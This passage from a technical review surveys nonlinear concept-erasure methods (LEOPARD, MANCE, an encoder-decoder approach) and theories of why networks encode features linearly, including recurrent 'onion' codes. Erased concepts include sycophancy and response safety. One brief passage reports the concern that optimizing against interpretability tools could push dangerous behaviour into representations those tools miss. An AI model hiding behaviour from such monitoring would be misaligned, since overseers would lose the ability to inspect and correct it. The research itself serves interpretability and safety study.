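Obliviator's output may also be impossible to put back into a network. Avitan and colleagues point out that the number of entries in the output depends on how many functions the last round selects, but the next layer of a language model only accepts vectors of a fixed size. This doesn't matter for a separate classifier trained on the output, but amnesic probing and concept scrubbing can't use the output without some further conversion.

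### Matching whole distributions with a projection

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) also try to make the classes indistinguishable, but their edit is an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes the class distributions as similar as possible. It measures similarity by comparing the classes' means in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, where two classes have the same mean only if their distributions are identical. LEOPARD works best after an orthogonal version of LEACE has removed the linear information.

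LEOPARD therefore protects against nonlinear classifiers with a linear edit, and the number of dimensions it removes roughly indicates how widely a concept is spread. In BERT's vectors for the biographies dataset, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEOPARD removed 618 dimensions here, while LEACE has to remove only one to stop linear classifiers. Better optimization might find a smaller set, but the gap is so large that a single linear edit is probably a poor way to remove nonlinear information about gender from BERT.

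On tweets labelled by dialect, LEOPARD did worse than two earlier methods that edit the vectors with neural networks. Those methods reduced accuracy on dialect to 53.7% (guessing gives 50%) and left accuracy on sentiment at 73.9%. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions left them at 57.2% and 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that linear projections are inherently limited when a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

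A projected vector has as many entries as the original, so it can go back into the network. But the later layers would receive vectors that lack most of their usual variation. Scrubbing severely disrupted language models when it removed fewer than 20 directions per layer, so removing hundreds would probably do much more damage.

### Staying close to natural vectors

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, addresses this kind of damage. It assumes that the vectors a network produces from real text lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. An edit that moves a vector along this surface should disturb other information less than an edit in an arbitrary direction. MANCE repeats the following steps, for 60 rounds in the experiments:

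1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each vector. (The network is retrained every eight rounds.)
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which they differ from one another. These approximate the surface near that point.
3. Project the direction from step 1 onto the surface, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary a lot.
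4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most 10% of its average distance to its neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. Avitan and colleagues leave out higher moments because they consider them too unstable to estimate from about 7,000 examples.

They tested the methods in 119 settings. In 39 of these, they tried to erase one of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response) from one of the 13 language models, and the other 80 concerned attributes of faces in photographs. They measured surgicality by the drop in accuracy on a related concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. MANCE++ could keep this drop to at most three points in 37 of the 39 language settings, and in 32 of those it also brought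 a nonlinear classifier's accuracy to within half a point of the guessing rate. LEACE did both in 5 of the 39.

The results were less complete for closely related concepts. For faces, Avitan and colleagues also measured how each edit affected the five attributes most correlated with the erased one. MANCE++ could keep the drop within one point for only 19 of the 40 attributes, and within three points for 34.

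The amount of information LEACE left behind also depended on the concept. For sycophancy, LEACE and the covariance step together reduced nonlinear accuracy to 56.3%, close to the guessing rate of 56.0%. The same two steps left 14.8 points of leakage for gender and 11.5 for safety. So even within the same models, simple closed-form edits are enough to erase only some concepts.

The exact scores warrant caution. Avitan and colleagues describe them as measurements made with a particular kind of classifier, not guarantees. The classifier had only 128 hidden units, and a larger one might detect more leakage. For each method that works in rounds, they also reported the round with the least leakage on the test data. This favours such methods over LEACE, which has only one result. Their figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. It met the surgicality limits in only 13 to 19 of the 39 language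 settings in one comparison, but in all 39 in another.

Another version of the method moves vectors in any direction, to test whether staying near the surface matters. It left between 5.7 and 10 points of leakage and met the limits in fewer settings. But it also used one step size for all vectors instead of adapting it to each vector's neighbours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying near the surface.

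MANCE's output has the right size to go back into a network, and it should be closer to what the later layers normally receive than the output of an unconstrained edit. However, the leakage and surgicality scores come from classifiers trained on the edited vectors at each model's middle layer. These scores are computed without running the later layers, so they don't measure whether the edit changes the model's behavior or how well the model still predicts text. MANCE also needs a store of unedited vectors whenever it edits a new one, and fitting it took about eight minutes in one benchmark, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

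### An encoder and decoder with a conditional guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that no classifier can recover the concept. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a conditional one. They train an encoder e that turns the vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder d that reconstructs x from z and the concept's value c. The training loss is

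$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C)$,

with the first term averaged over the data. Because the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't need to contain it. The first term makes the encoder keep everything else that is needed to rebuild x, and the second penalizes any dependence between z and the concept.

The guarantee assumes that each vector has the form x = f(u, c), where u is everything except the concept c, that different pairs of u and c always give different vectors, and that u and c are independent. If the decoder also reconstructs x perfectly and z is independent of c, then no classifier of any kind can predict c from z, and no other function of x that is independent of c preserves more information about x.

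The protection follows directly from the independence of z and c, so the theorem's main contribution is to show that nothing else is lost. It doesn't show that training will reach either condition, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that independence of u and c is an idealization. In the biographies, for example, u includes a person's profession, which is correlated with gender. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption caused correspondingly small losses.

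The table compares results for gender in BERT's vectors. The figures for LEOPARD and the unedited vectors come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others come from Simai and colleagues. The two groups used different classifiers, so small differences between their figures mean little.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
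| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The encoder and decoder lost much less information about professions than the other methods, without using profession labels. But erasure was less complete on vectors from Llama 3.2 1B, where the result that preserved 81% accuracy in predicting professions still allowed predicting gender with 63% accuracy.

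The erased vector z can't go straight into the next layer, which expects something like x. But the decoder can turn z back into an ordinary vector using the same concept value for every input, and since this output depends only on z, it is as independent of the concept as z is. In practice, Simai and colleagues found that errors can accumulate when a language model generates text with its hidden states replaced in this way. They therefore kept the original state h and added only a difference:

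$h' = h + \beta\,[\,d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\,]$.

With β = 1, the edit produces the decoded vector for the new value c′ plus the part of h that the decoder did not reconstruct. That part may contain information about the concept, so the edit steers the model without necessarily erasing anything.

They used it to reduce toxic language in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. At the mildest setting, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. An affine method that matches means and covariances reached a toxicity of 0.078 and a perplexity of 3.94, and its text stayed about as close to the prompt's topic. The gain from nonlinearity was small, which makes sense because they edited the last layer, which is followed only by a linear output layer. Editing a middle layer would have tested nonlinear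 steering more directly.

### Whether general nonlinear erasure is tractable

*LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept while preserving other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. The paper argues that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, which would make extraction intractable under standard assumptions about computational complexity. If the generating process is known, one could cut the causal links between the concept and the vectors.

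For example, suppose part of a vector contains an encrypted message giving a person's gender and profession. Somebody with the key can read both. Without the key, messages about men and women look equally random, so even a million labelled examples wouldn't help a method learn what to change. Deleting the whole message would erase the gender, but it would destroy the profession too.

The first step of the argument is suspected but has not been proven. If damage is acceptable, erasing information can be easier than extracting it, because the information can simply be deleted. The argument therefore depends heavily on the requirement to preserve other information. The requirement to stop every classifier is also very demanding. A classifier without the key can't read an encrypted message, so erasure is only needed against someone who has the key. A network that used an encrypted feature would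 need the key in its weights, where researchers could look for it.

Obliviator and MANCE challenge the practical pessimism behind the conjecture. Kernelized erasure had suggested that each method would protect only against the classifiers it was designed for, but the newer methods reduce nonlinear classifiers to near-chance accuracy on real vectors, often with little damage. This is evidence that current models do not hide gender or safety the way encryption hides a message.

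These methods don't refute the conjecture, which is about the worst case. Obliviator assumes that dependence is smooth, an assumption encryption is designed to violate. MANCE can only remove what its small neural network detects. The guarantee for the encoder and decoder doesn't require knowing the function f that generates the vectors, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture because it only describes an ideal solution, without providing an efficient way to find it. With the encrypted message, HSIC would be close to zero on any realistic sample, so the encoder could leave the message untouched and still achieve an excellent training loss.

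The encodings that training produces are probably more important than the worst case for predicting what future architectures will do. A network trained by gradient descent has to learn to decode its own encodings, so they should be much simpler than a cipher, though they could still be too complex for existing methods.

### Training a network under linear erasure

One advantage of editing a network after training is that the network cannot adapt to the edit. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network scrubbed during training would adapt by learning to encode the concept nonlinearly.

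The image experiments suggest that networks can learn from nonlinear information when linear information is missing. After LEACE, no linear classifier could predict the class from the pixels, but the networks still learned the task. They needed more data and ended with a higher loss, which fits other evidence that networks learn simple statistics first. A linear constraint during training might therefore slow a network's use of a concept without preventing it.

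Backfiring suggests the same thing. QLEACE removed the linear and quadratic information but added information in a more complex form, which ConvNeXt and Swin made little use of at first and then learned quite suddenly. If a scrubbed network did the same, the constraint could appear to work in a short training run but fail in a longer one. QLEACE did not backfire with the simple feedforward networks on CIFAR-10, so the outcome could depend on the architecture.

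Quirke and Belrose erased information from the input images, so the data determined what nonlinear information was left. Under concept scrubbing, however, the layers before each edit can learn to write the concept in a new form, and the layers after it can learn to read that form. For example, they could store the concept in the size of a number instead of its sign, which LEACE would leave intact and a single layer could decode. The constraint might therefore be much easier to get around than the image experiments suggest. Gradient descent would still have to find such an encoding, and the early layers benefit from writing it only if the later layers have begun to read it.

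## Why networks tend to store features linearly

A network scrubbed of a concept during training would have to encode that concept nonlinearly. Ordinary training allows linear encodings and seems to produce them for many features. Researchers have attributed this to the way layers read their input, the training objective, the statistics of text and the order in which networks learn. A new architecture could remove some of these causes but not others.

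### Reading through a weight matrix

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that networks tend to store features linearly because of how a typical layer works. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to it. The neuron can therefore respond directly to a feature only if some weighted sum tracks the feature's value. A feature with its own direction usually meets this condition, so the next layer can use it in a single step. The network would first have to use neurons to decode a feature stored nonlinearly. If training favours solutions that use fewer neurons, it should favour linear storage.

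Linear codes are also easy for a network to produce, because a neuron that compares its input with a pattern responds more strongly when the match is closer. They may also help a network generalize, since a layer that has learned to respond to a direction will respond to it in unfamiliar inputs too.

Many transformers already violate the premise that a unit can read only weighted sums. LLaMA models, for example, use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function. The simplest version, called a bilinear unit, omits the smooth function. Because it can multiply entries of its input, it can read both of the earlier toy features, the magnitude and the exclusive-or, in one step, as an attention score can. But the LLaMA models in the scrubbing experiment still depended heavily on the linear trace of part of speech, so multiplication alone does not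 make linear features disappear.

A network can also spread the decoding over several layers. Elhage and colleagues concede this and describe their claim that nonlinear codes are inefficient as an intuition. They suggest testing it with autoencoders that have several layers on each side of a very narrow middle, where a nonlinear code would save the most space.

The amount of computation needed to decode a nonlinear feature probably depends on how many layers use it. Two ordinary neurons can decode a magnitude, which is a negligible share of a layer with thousands of neurons. But if twenty later layers use the feature, each has to repeat the decoding unless one of them writes the result back to the residual stream. The result then has its own direction, which makes the feature linear. There is much less pressure toward linearity when only one layer reads the feature. An architecture could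 therefore weaken this cause of linearity by having fewer layers read each vector, or by putting more computation between one shared vector and the next.

Even when the argument holds, it supports linear storage but not necessarily linear editing. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored the four most important ones as two opposite pairs. Each pair shares a line, with one feature stored as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and the network separates them with the function max(0, x). Both features are linearly represented, but erasing the line removes both, so they are entangled in the sense defined earlier.

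### The softmax output and gradient descent

Another explanation starts from the last step of a language model. The model computes a vector f(x) for the context x and has a vector g(y) for each token y. Its softmax output turns their dot products into probabilities:

$p(y \mid x) = \dfrac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$.

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, which leaves

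$\ln \dfrac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot (g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen}))$.

The left side is called the log-odds. Whatever computation produced f(x), the model's log-odds are a linear function of it.

This doesn't fully determine the geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the context vectors and token vectors can be transformed together without changing any probability. Such a transformation can change the angle between the gender and language directions, so the objective alone cannot make different concepts perpendicular. But parallel vectors stay parallel under any invertible linear map, so the objective can still determine whether king minus queen is parallel to man minus woman.

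Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved two results about when networks store features linearly. In their model, every token corresponds to a unique combination of yes/no concepts, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

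The first result concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the log-odds of male to female are the same in all of them, and the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Then

$f(x) \cdot [(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})) - (g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman}))] = 0$

for every such context. The bracket is therefore perpendicular to all these context vectors, which means that the two word differences are identical within the space that the contexts span. This follows from the softmax formula and needs no assumption about the rest of the network.

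The weak premise is that the log-odds are constant across contexts. This holds if concepts are independent, but gender and occupation, for example, are not, since a context about plumbers makes "he" more likely than a context about nurses does. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the word differences lie in a subspace with few dimensions.

The second result uses contexts that settle the concept. After a context that requires a female word, the ideal probability of "king" is zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the log-odds. Let Δ be the vector of a male word minus that of its female counterpart, and let $f_m$ and $f_f$ be the vectors of a male and a female context. Jiang and colleagues study the loss

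$e^{-\Delta \cdot f_m} + e^{\Delta \cdot f_f}$.

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of $f_m$ to Δ and subtracts a positive multiple of $f_f$, so every word pair's Δ moves along the same two vectors, wherever it started. For example, if $f_m = (1, 0)$ and $f_f = (-1, 0)$, training increases only the first entry of Δ. Suppose the differences for king/queen and man/woman start at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. Once the first entry of each reaches 5, their cosine is 0.98.

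Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches 1 when the context vectors stay fixed. They prove the same result when training also adjusts the context vectors, provided the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In that case, the difference between the contexts also aligns with the word differences. However, the loss covers only part of next-token prediction. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosines were all above 0.97. In LLaMA-2 7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned better with the matching word differences than with most unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

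The paper concludes that linear structure "is not specific to the choice of model architecture". This follows partly from a simplification in its model, which gives each context its own freely adjustable vector and has no layers. The result therefore applies to both a transformer and a recurrent network with the same output layer, but it describes only the vector that enters that layer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem from 2024. Under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that produce the same probabilities or in none. Two architectures that learned exactly the same predictions would then both have such a property or both lack it, although real models never match exactly.

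The middle layers matter more for erasure, but the theory explains little about them. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments, linear structure is clearest in these layers. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, linear probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. In the experiments they collected, nonlinear representations appeared most often in the last layers. They list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

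The residual stream might extend the pressure toward linear features from the output layer to earlier layers. What a middle layer writes to the stream also reaches the output layer directly, and training with the softmax objective favors writing that aligns with the token vectors. This could explain some of the linearity in the middle of a transformer, but not why it is clearer there than at the end. The effect would also disappear in an architecture without a direct path to the output.

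The softmax argument is even weaker for vectors that are not used directly to predict a token. If a model performs many steps of internal computation and training scores only the final answer, the intermediate vectors affect the loss only through the later steps. Replacing the softmax output would remove the argument entirely, though other arguments might still apply. Jiang and colleagues cite a derivation of linear structure in text-to-image diffusion models that does not use softmax.

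### Regularities in the text

Word vectors had linear structure long before transformers existed, which suggests that some of it comes from language. Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2016. In their model, a hidden topic vector drifts slowly over a sphere as a text proceeds, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the topic vector. For two words w and u with d-dimensional vectors, it follows that

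$\ln \dfrac{p(w, u)}{p(w)\,p(u)} \approx \dfrac{v_w \cdot v_u}{d}$.

The left side measures how much more often the words occur near each other than they would by chance. Now suppose that each word u is more common near "king" than near "queen" by the same factor as near "man" compared with "woman". "Crown" may be equally common near both members of a pair, while "his" is more common near the male words. Taking logarithms gives

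$v_u \cdot (v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}) \approx v_u \cdot (v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}})$

for every u. If the words u are varied enough, the two differences must be nearly equal.

The same ratios are in the training text whatever the architecture, so if the ratios cause linearity, it should survive a change of architecture. But ratios become vector differences only because the model relates dot products to log probabilities. A network has to learn the ratios to predict text well, though its middle layers could store them in another form. The argument therefore shares a premise with the softmax explanation, at least as an argument for exact linearity.

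The regularities hold for only some analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but less than 30% in a larger benchmark.

For modern language models, the best evidence comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated everything the network does between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the final vector o that predicts the answer by an affine map:

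$o \approx Ws + b$.

They estimated W by averaging the network's derivatives over eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give the answer for a different subject. The share of successful edits is called causality.

Causality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. It was consistently above 90% once they had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which Merullo and colleagues could test at checkpoints throughout training, the threshold did not depend on when the model reached it. The relationship also generalized between models. A predictor fitted to OLMo estimated how often answers occurred in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared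 with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy.

Some rare facts were exceptions. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. Causality was only 44%, so the model evidently knew many of these facts even though no single affine map could control them.

If rarity weakens linear structure, successfully erasing part of speech is little evidence that rare, specialized knowledge can be removed the same way. However, an affine map can fail without linear erasure failing, because a linear probe may still read the constellation from the star's vector even if later layers process that vector nonlinearly.

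The evidence is also correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not train models on texts that differed only in how often a fact appeared, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. The results support the idea that the data matters, but all three models were transformers, so the effect may not be equally strong in another architecture. The higher threshold for the smaller OLMo model suggests that the model matters too.

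### Means before higher-order statistics

Training may also favour linear features because networks learn them first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed a distributional simplicity bias, in which networks trained by stochastic gradient descent first use differences between class means, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics.

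Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by constructing data that matched the training set in its low-order statistics but was otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified this data well early in training but not later. The researchers also edited images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class.

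Similarly, language models' predictions early in training follow the overall frequencies of tokens, according to evidence reviewed in *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study training as well as finished models. Early in training, the models also develop a subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it.

These experiments concern a network's input data, so conclusions about its internal vectors require a further step. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output. When a linear reader starts from a constant guess, its weights first move along the differences between class means, as the derivative in the proof of linear guardedness shows. If the means are equal, the weights don't move. Once the weights are nonzero, gradient descent also changes the earlier layers to push the classes further apart along those weights. A small accidental difference in means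 could therefore grow into a strong linear feature before any layer has learned to decode a nonlinear one.

This feedback needs only gradient descent and layers that can respond to means, so most new architectures would keep it. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions a study consistent with this account, in which linear probes on intermediate checkpoints could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining.

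But an early preference doesn't determine the final encoding. As training continued, the networks of Belrose and colleagues stopped doing well on the data with matched low-order statistics, presumably because they had come to rely on more complex information. Networks can also learn a task when no difference in means is left, as shown by the LEACE-edited images described in the previous section. Training could replace a linear encoding that already works if the network is short of dimensions, because nonlinear decoding can fit more features into the same space.

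The simplicity bias may partly be another effect of the data rather than a property of the networks. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that low-order statistics happen to describe many of the patterns that are frequent in nature.

### How concept directions align during training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (July 2026) present a mathematical theory that connects the influence of data with that of the network. They study pictures with two concepts, shape and colour. Let $u_{red}$ be the mean vector of red squares minus that of red circles, and let $u_{blue}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. They call the cosine between these two vectors the abstraction α of the shape concept. If α is 1, shape has the same direction in both colours.

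Abstraction determines how well a single linear edit works across contexts. Suppose all four kinds of picture are equally common and $u_{red}$ and $u_{blue}$ have length 1. Linear erasure has to remove their average. After an orthogonal projection that does this, squares and circles of the same colour still differ by a vector of length

$\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/2}$.

This is 0.22 if α is 0.9 and 0.5 if α is 0.5. The remainder cancels in the overall means but is still readable within each colour, as with the surgeons and nurses in the earlier example.

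With s = ±1 for shape and c = ±1 for colour, one can write the mean vector of each kind of picture as

$m + s\,S + c\,C + sc\,I$.

The vector I contains the part of the shape difference that depends on colour. It is the direction of the exclusive-or of shape and colour. Since $u_{red} = 2(S + I)$ and $u_{blue} = 2(S - I)$, perpendicular S and I give

$\alpha = \dfrac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$, with $\nu = \dfrac{\|I\|^2}{\|S\|^2}$.

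For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues solve the training process exactly. Abstraction in the hidden layer eventually reaches

$\alpha_\infty = \dfrac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$,

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the values of ν for the inputs and the targets. Ordinary classification with separate labels for shape and colour has $\nu_y = 0$, so abstraction becomes perfect. Next-token prediction can have a larger $\nu_y$, since its targets are samples of text and not clean labels of concepts. If $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, for example, abstraction ends at only 0.33.

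The scale of the initial weights affects what happens before that. In the usual case, where inputs and targets together favour the shape signal, abstraction rises above its final value and then declines. It comes close to 1 and can stay there for a long time if the initial weights are very small, but hardly exceeds its final value if they are large. A network could therefore look almost perfectly linear when its developers stop training, even though longer training would make it less linear. In small convolutional networks, maximum abstraction was also lower when the initial weights were larger, as the theory predicts.

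Depth brings abstraction closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the last one ends at

$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\infty = \dfrac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \dfrac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$,

where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the abstraction of the inputs and targets. If they are 0 and 0.9, abstraction ends at 0.63 with one hidden layer and at 0.87 with ten. Within a network, it also moves steadily from the input's value towards that of the last layer. This matched the convolutional networks and DINOv3, an image transformer, and Yang and colleagues found a similar increase between two successive areas of the macaque visual system. But a steady change cannot produce the peak in the middle layers that Lee and colleagues describe for language models. The experiments measured different things, mostly the accuracy of probes and the effect of steering,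 so this may not be a contradiction, but the theory doesn't solve their puzzle.

When a network's nonlinearity is the error function, which flattens out at both ends, the results are close to those for linear networks. With ReLU, the function max(0, x), abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even perfectly clean targets don't guarantee an abstraction of 1.

Yang and colleagues also compare the weighted sums that enter a nonlinear function (the preactivations) with the activations that come out. They prove for very wide two-layer networks that

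$\alpha_{\text{activations}} = A\,\alpha_{\text{preactivations}}$, with $0 \le A \le 1$,

for both the error function and versions of ReLU. The nonlinearity thus never strengthens a positive abstraction and usually weakens it.

To test this in trained transformers, they replaced the nonlinear function GELU in one block with the identity, which returns its input unchanged, and measured abstraction right after the block. In DINOv3, this improved or preserved the abstraction of shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, it increased abstraction for all 18 concepts tested, each the difference between words in two languages. Linear probes also generalized at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

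These results agree with the law but don't show that the law caused them. The proof doesn't cover GELU, and removing GELU changes everything the block computes, not just the geometry of one concept. The exact solutions also assume that the output weights are always optimal and that the data has a convenient symmetry. If the law does hold more widely, where a design places its nonlinear functions matters. A transformer block passes its neurons' outputs through another weight matrix before adding them to the residual stream. An architecture that instead shares vectors directly after a nonlinear function, or repeatedly passes its memory through one, might have less consistent concept directions.

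### The claim that networks are almost linear

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, made a much broader claim, which he labelled speculative. He argued that the representations inside deep networks are almost completely linear, even though the function from input to output is not. His evidence includes the success of linear probes and of erasing subspaces, and the fact that moving in a straight line through an image generator's internal space can gradually add sunglasses to a face. He also pointed out that averaging the weights of several models, or adding the changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning, often produces a model that works.

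The evidence about weights doesn't bear directly on erasure. One reply illustrates this with the function a sin(x) + b cos(y), which is linear in a and b but not in x and y. A network could respond almost linearly to small changes in its weights and still store gender nonlinearly, in the length of a vector.

Another reply listed counter-evidence, including the limits of kernelized erasure described earlier and the finding that language models fine-tuned on the same task can end up with separate solutions that work in different ways, so averaging their weights may fail. One of Millidge's proposed explanations is that large networks barely move from their initial state and so behave like linear approximations around it. This fits real networks poorly, because their linear approximations keep changing during training and none of them improves with more data as quickly as the real network does.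 Millidge agreed with this last point and suggested that feature representations are perhaps 90% linear, a figure he called completely uncalibrated.

The replies also contain an argument for linearity that doesn't depend on the training objective. A network with more features than dimensions has to tolerate interference, and nonlinear codes may be more fragile. For example, a code that uses ±1 for one class and ±3 for the other can fail once interference exceeds 1. A code that uses −3 for one class and 3 for the other can tolerate interference of up to 3 without longer vectors. The person who proposed this argument suspected that a general proof exists but did not know of one. Garg and colleagues' result that nonlinear decoding needs fewer dimensions favors nonlinear codes instead. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much noise the network can tolerate and how much computation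 it can use for decoding.

Millidge's most useful suggestion for predicting future designs is that architectures have evolved to be easy to train. Strongly nonlinear functions are hard to learn by gradient descent, and researchers have settled on activation functions such as ReLU and GELU that are close to linear over much of their range. A successful new architecture would have gone through the same selection. One reader gave a supporting anecdote about failing to train a simple network to compute the exclusive-or of five bits. Five ReLU neurons can represent this function, so the difficulty was in training. However, developers select for performance, not linear features, and gated units survived this selection even though they multiply their inputs.

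In a further reply, a commenter reported that the best direction for a concept seemed to turn slightly from layer to layer, so that directions 15 layers apart had a cosine similarity below 0.5. If so, a concept can be linear at every layer even though no single direction works throughout the network. This is another reason to fit a separate erasure edit at each layer, as concept scrubbing does.

Some of the apparent linearity could also come from how researchers look for it. Linear algebra is the tool they know best, and linear probes cannot find features that have no linear trace. Millidge called this possibility the failure case for his view. He added that developers who optimize a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools miss.

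## Features that trained networks store nonlinearly

Researchers who suspect that a network stores a feature nonlinearly have to guess the form of the code and test for it. Lee and colleagues list several nonlinear codes that researchers have found: numbers on spirals, weekdays on circles, and, in a recurrent network, tokens in layers like those of an onion. Linear erasure would work well on some of these features and badly on others.

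### Repeating a sequence from memory

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30 symbols. A special marker followed each sequence, and the network then had to output the tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input. At the marker, all the network's information about the sequence is in its recurrent state, a vector of 48 to 1,024 units.

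The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from 2014. A GRU updates its state by

$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$,

where $u_t$ is a new value computed from the current token and the previous state, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gate $z_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. At 0 the unit keeps its old value, and at 1 it takes the new one.

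Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network output the right mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens and an intervention on magnitude that the next part explains. The table shows accuracy in percent.

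| Units | Repeating the sequence | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position, so a linear edit should be able to remove one token without changing the rest. Medium-sized networks store pairs of tokens in separate subspaces. This suits a network that receives its own outputs as inputs, because it can look up the pair that starts with the token it just produced. Networks of the two smallest sizes do the task almost perfectly, but neither kind of linear intervention works on them.

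### How closing gates turn position into magnitude

The way the gates close in the trained networks may explain this. In a network with 1,024 units, different units close their gates abruptly at different times, so each group of units keeps a different token. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all units share the same gate value and that $u_t$ depends only on the current token. The weight of token j in the final state is then

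$z_j \prod_{t>j} (1 - z_t)$.

If the gate values for three tokens are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10. The state is a weighted sum of three token vectors in the same space, and only their sizes indicate the tokens' order. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time.

They built a toy model of this code in which each token has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. Because 0.4 is less than a half, every token outweighs all the later ones combined. To see how decoding works, let the only symbols be 1 and −1. The sequence (1, −1, 1) gives the state

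$1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$.

The value 0.76 is positive, so the first symbol is 1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the next symbol is −1. Adding 0.4 gives 0.16, so the last symbol is 1. The toy model learned to repeat sequences perfectly in all five training runs.

In the real networks, the magnitude intervention replaces symbol a with symbol b at position j by computing

$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_b - e_a)$.

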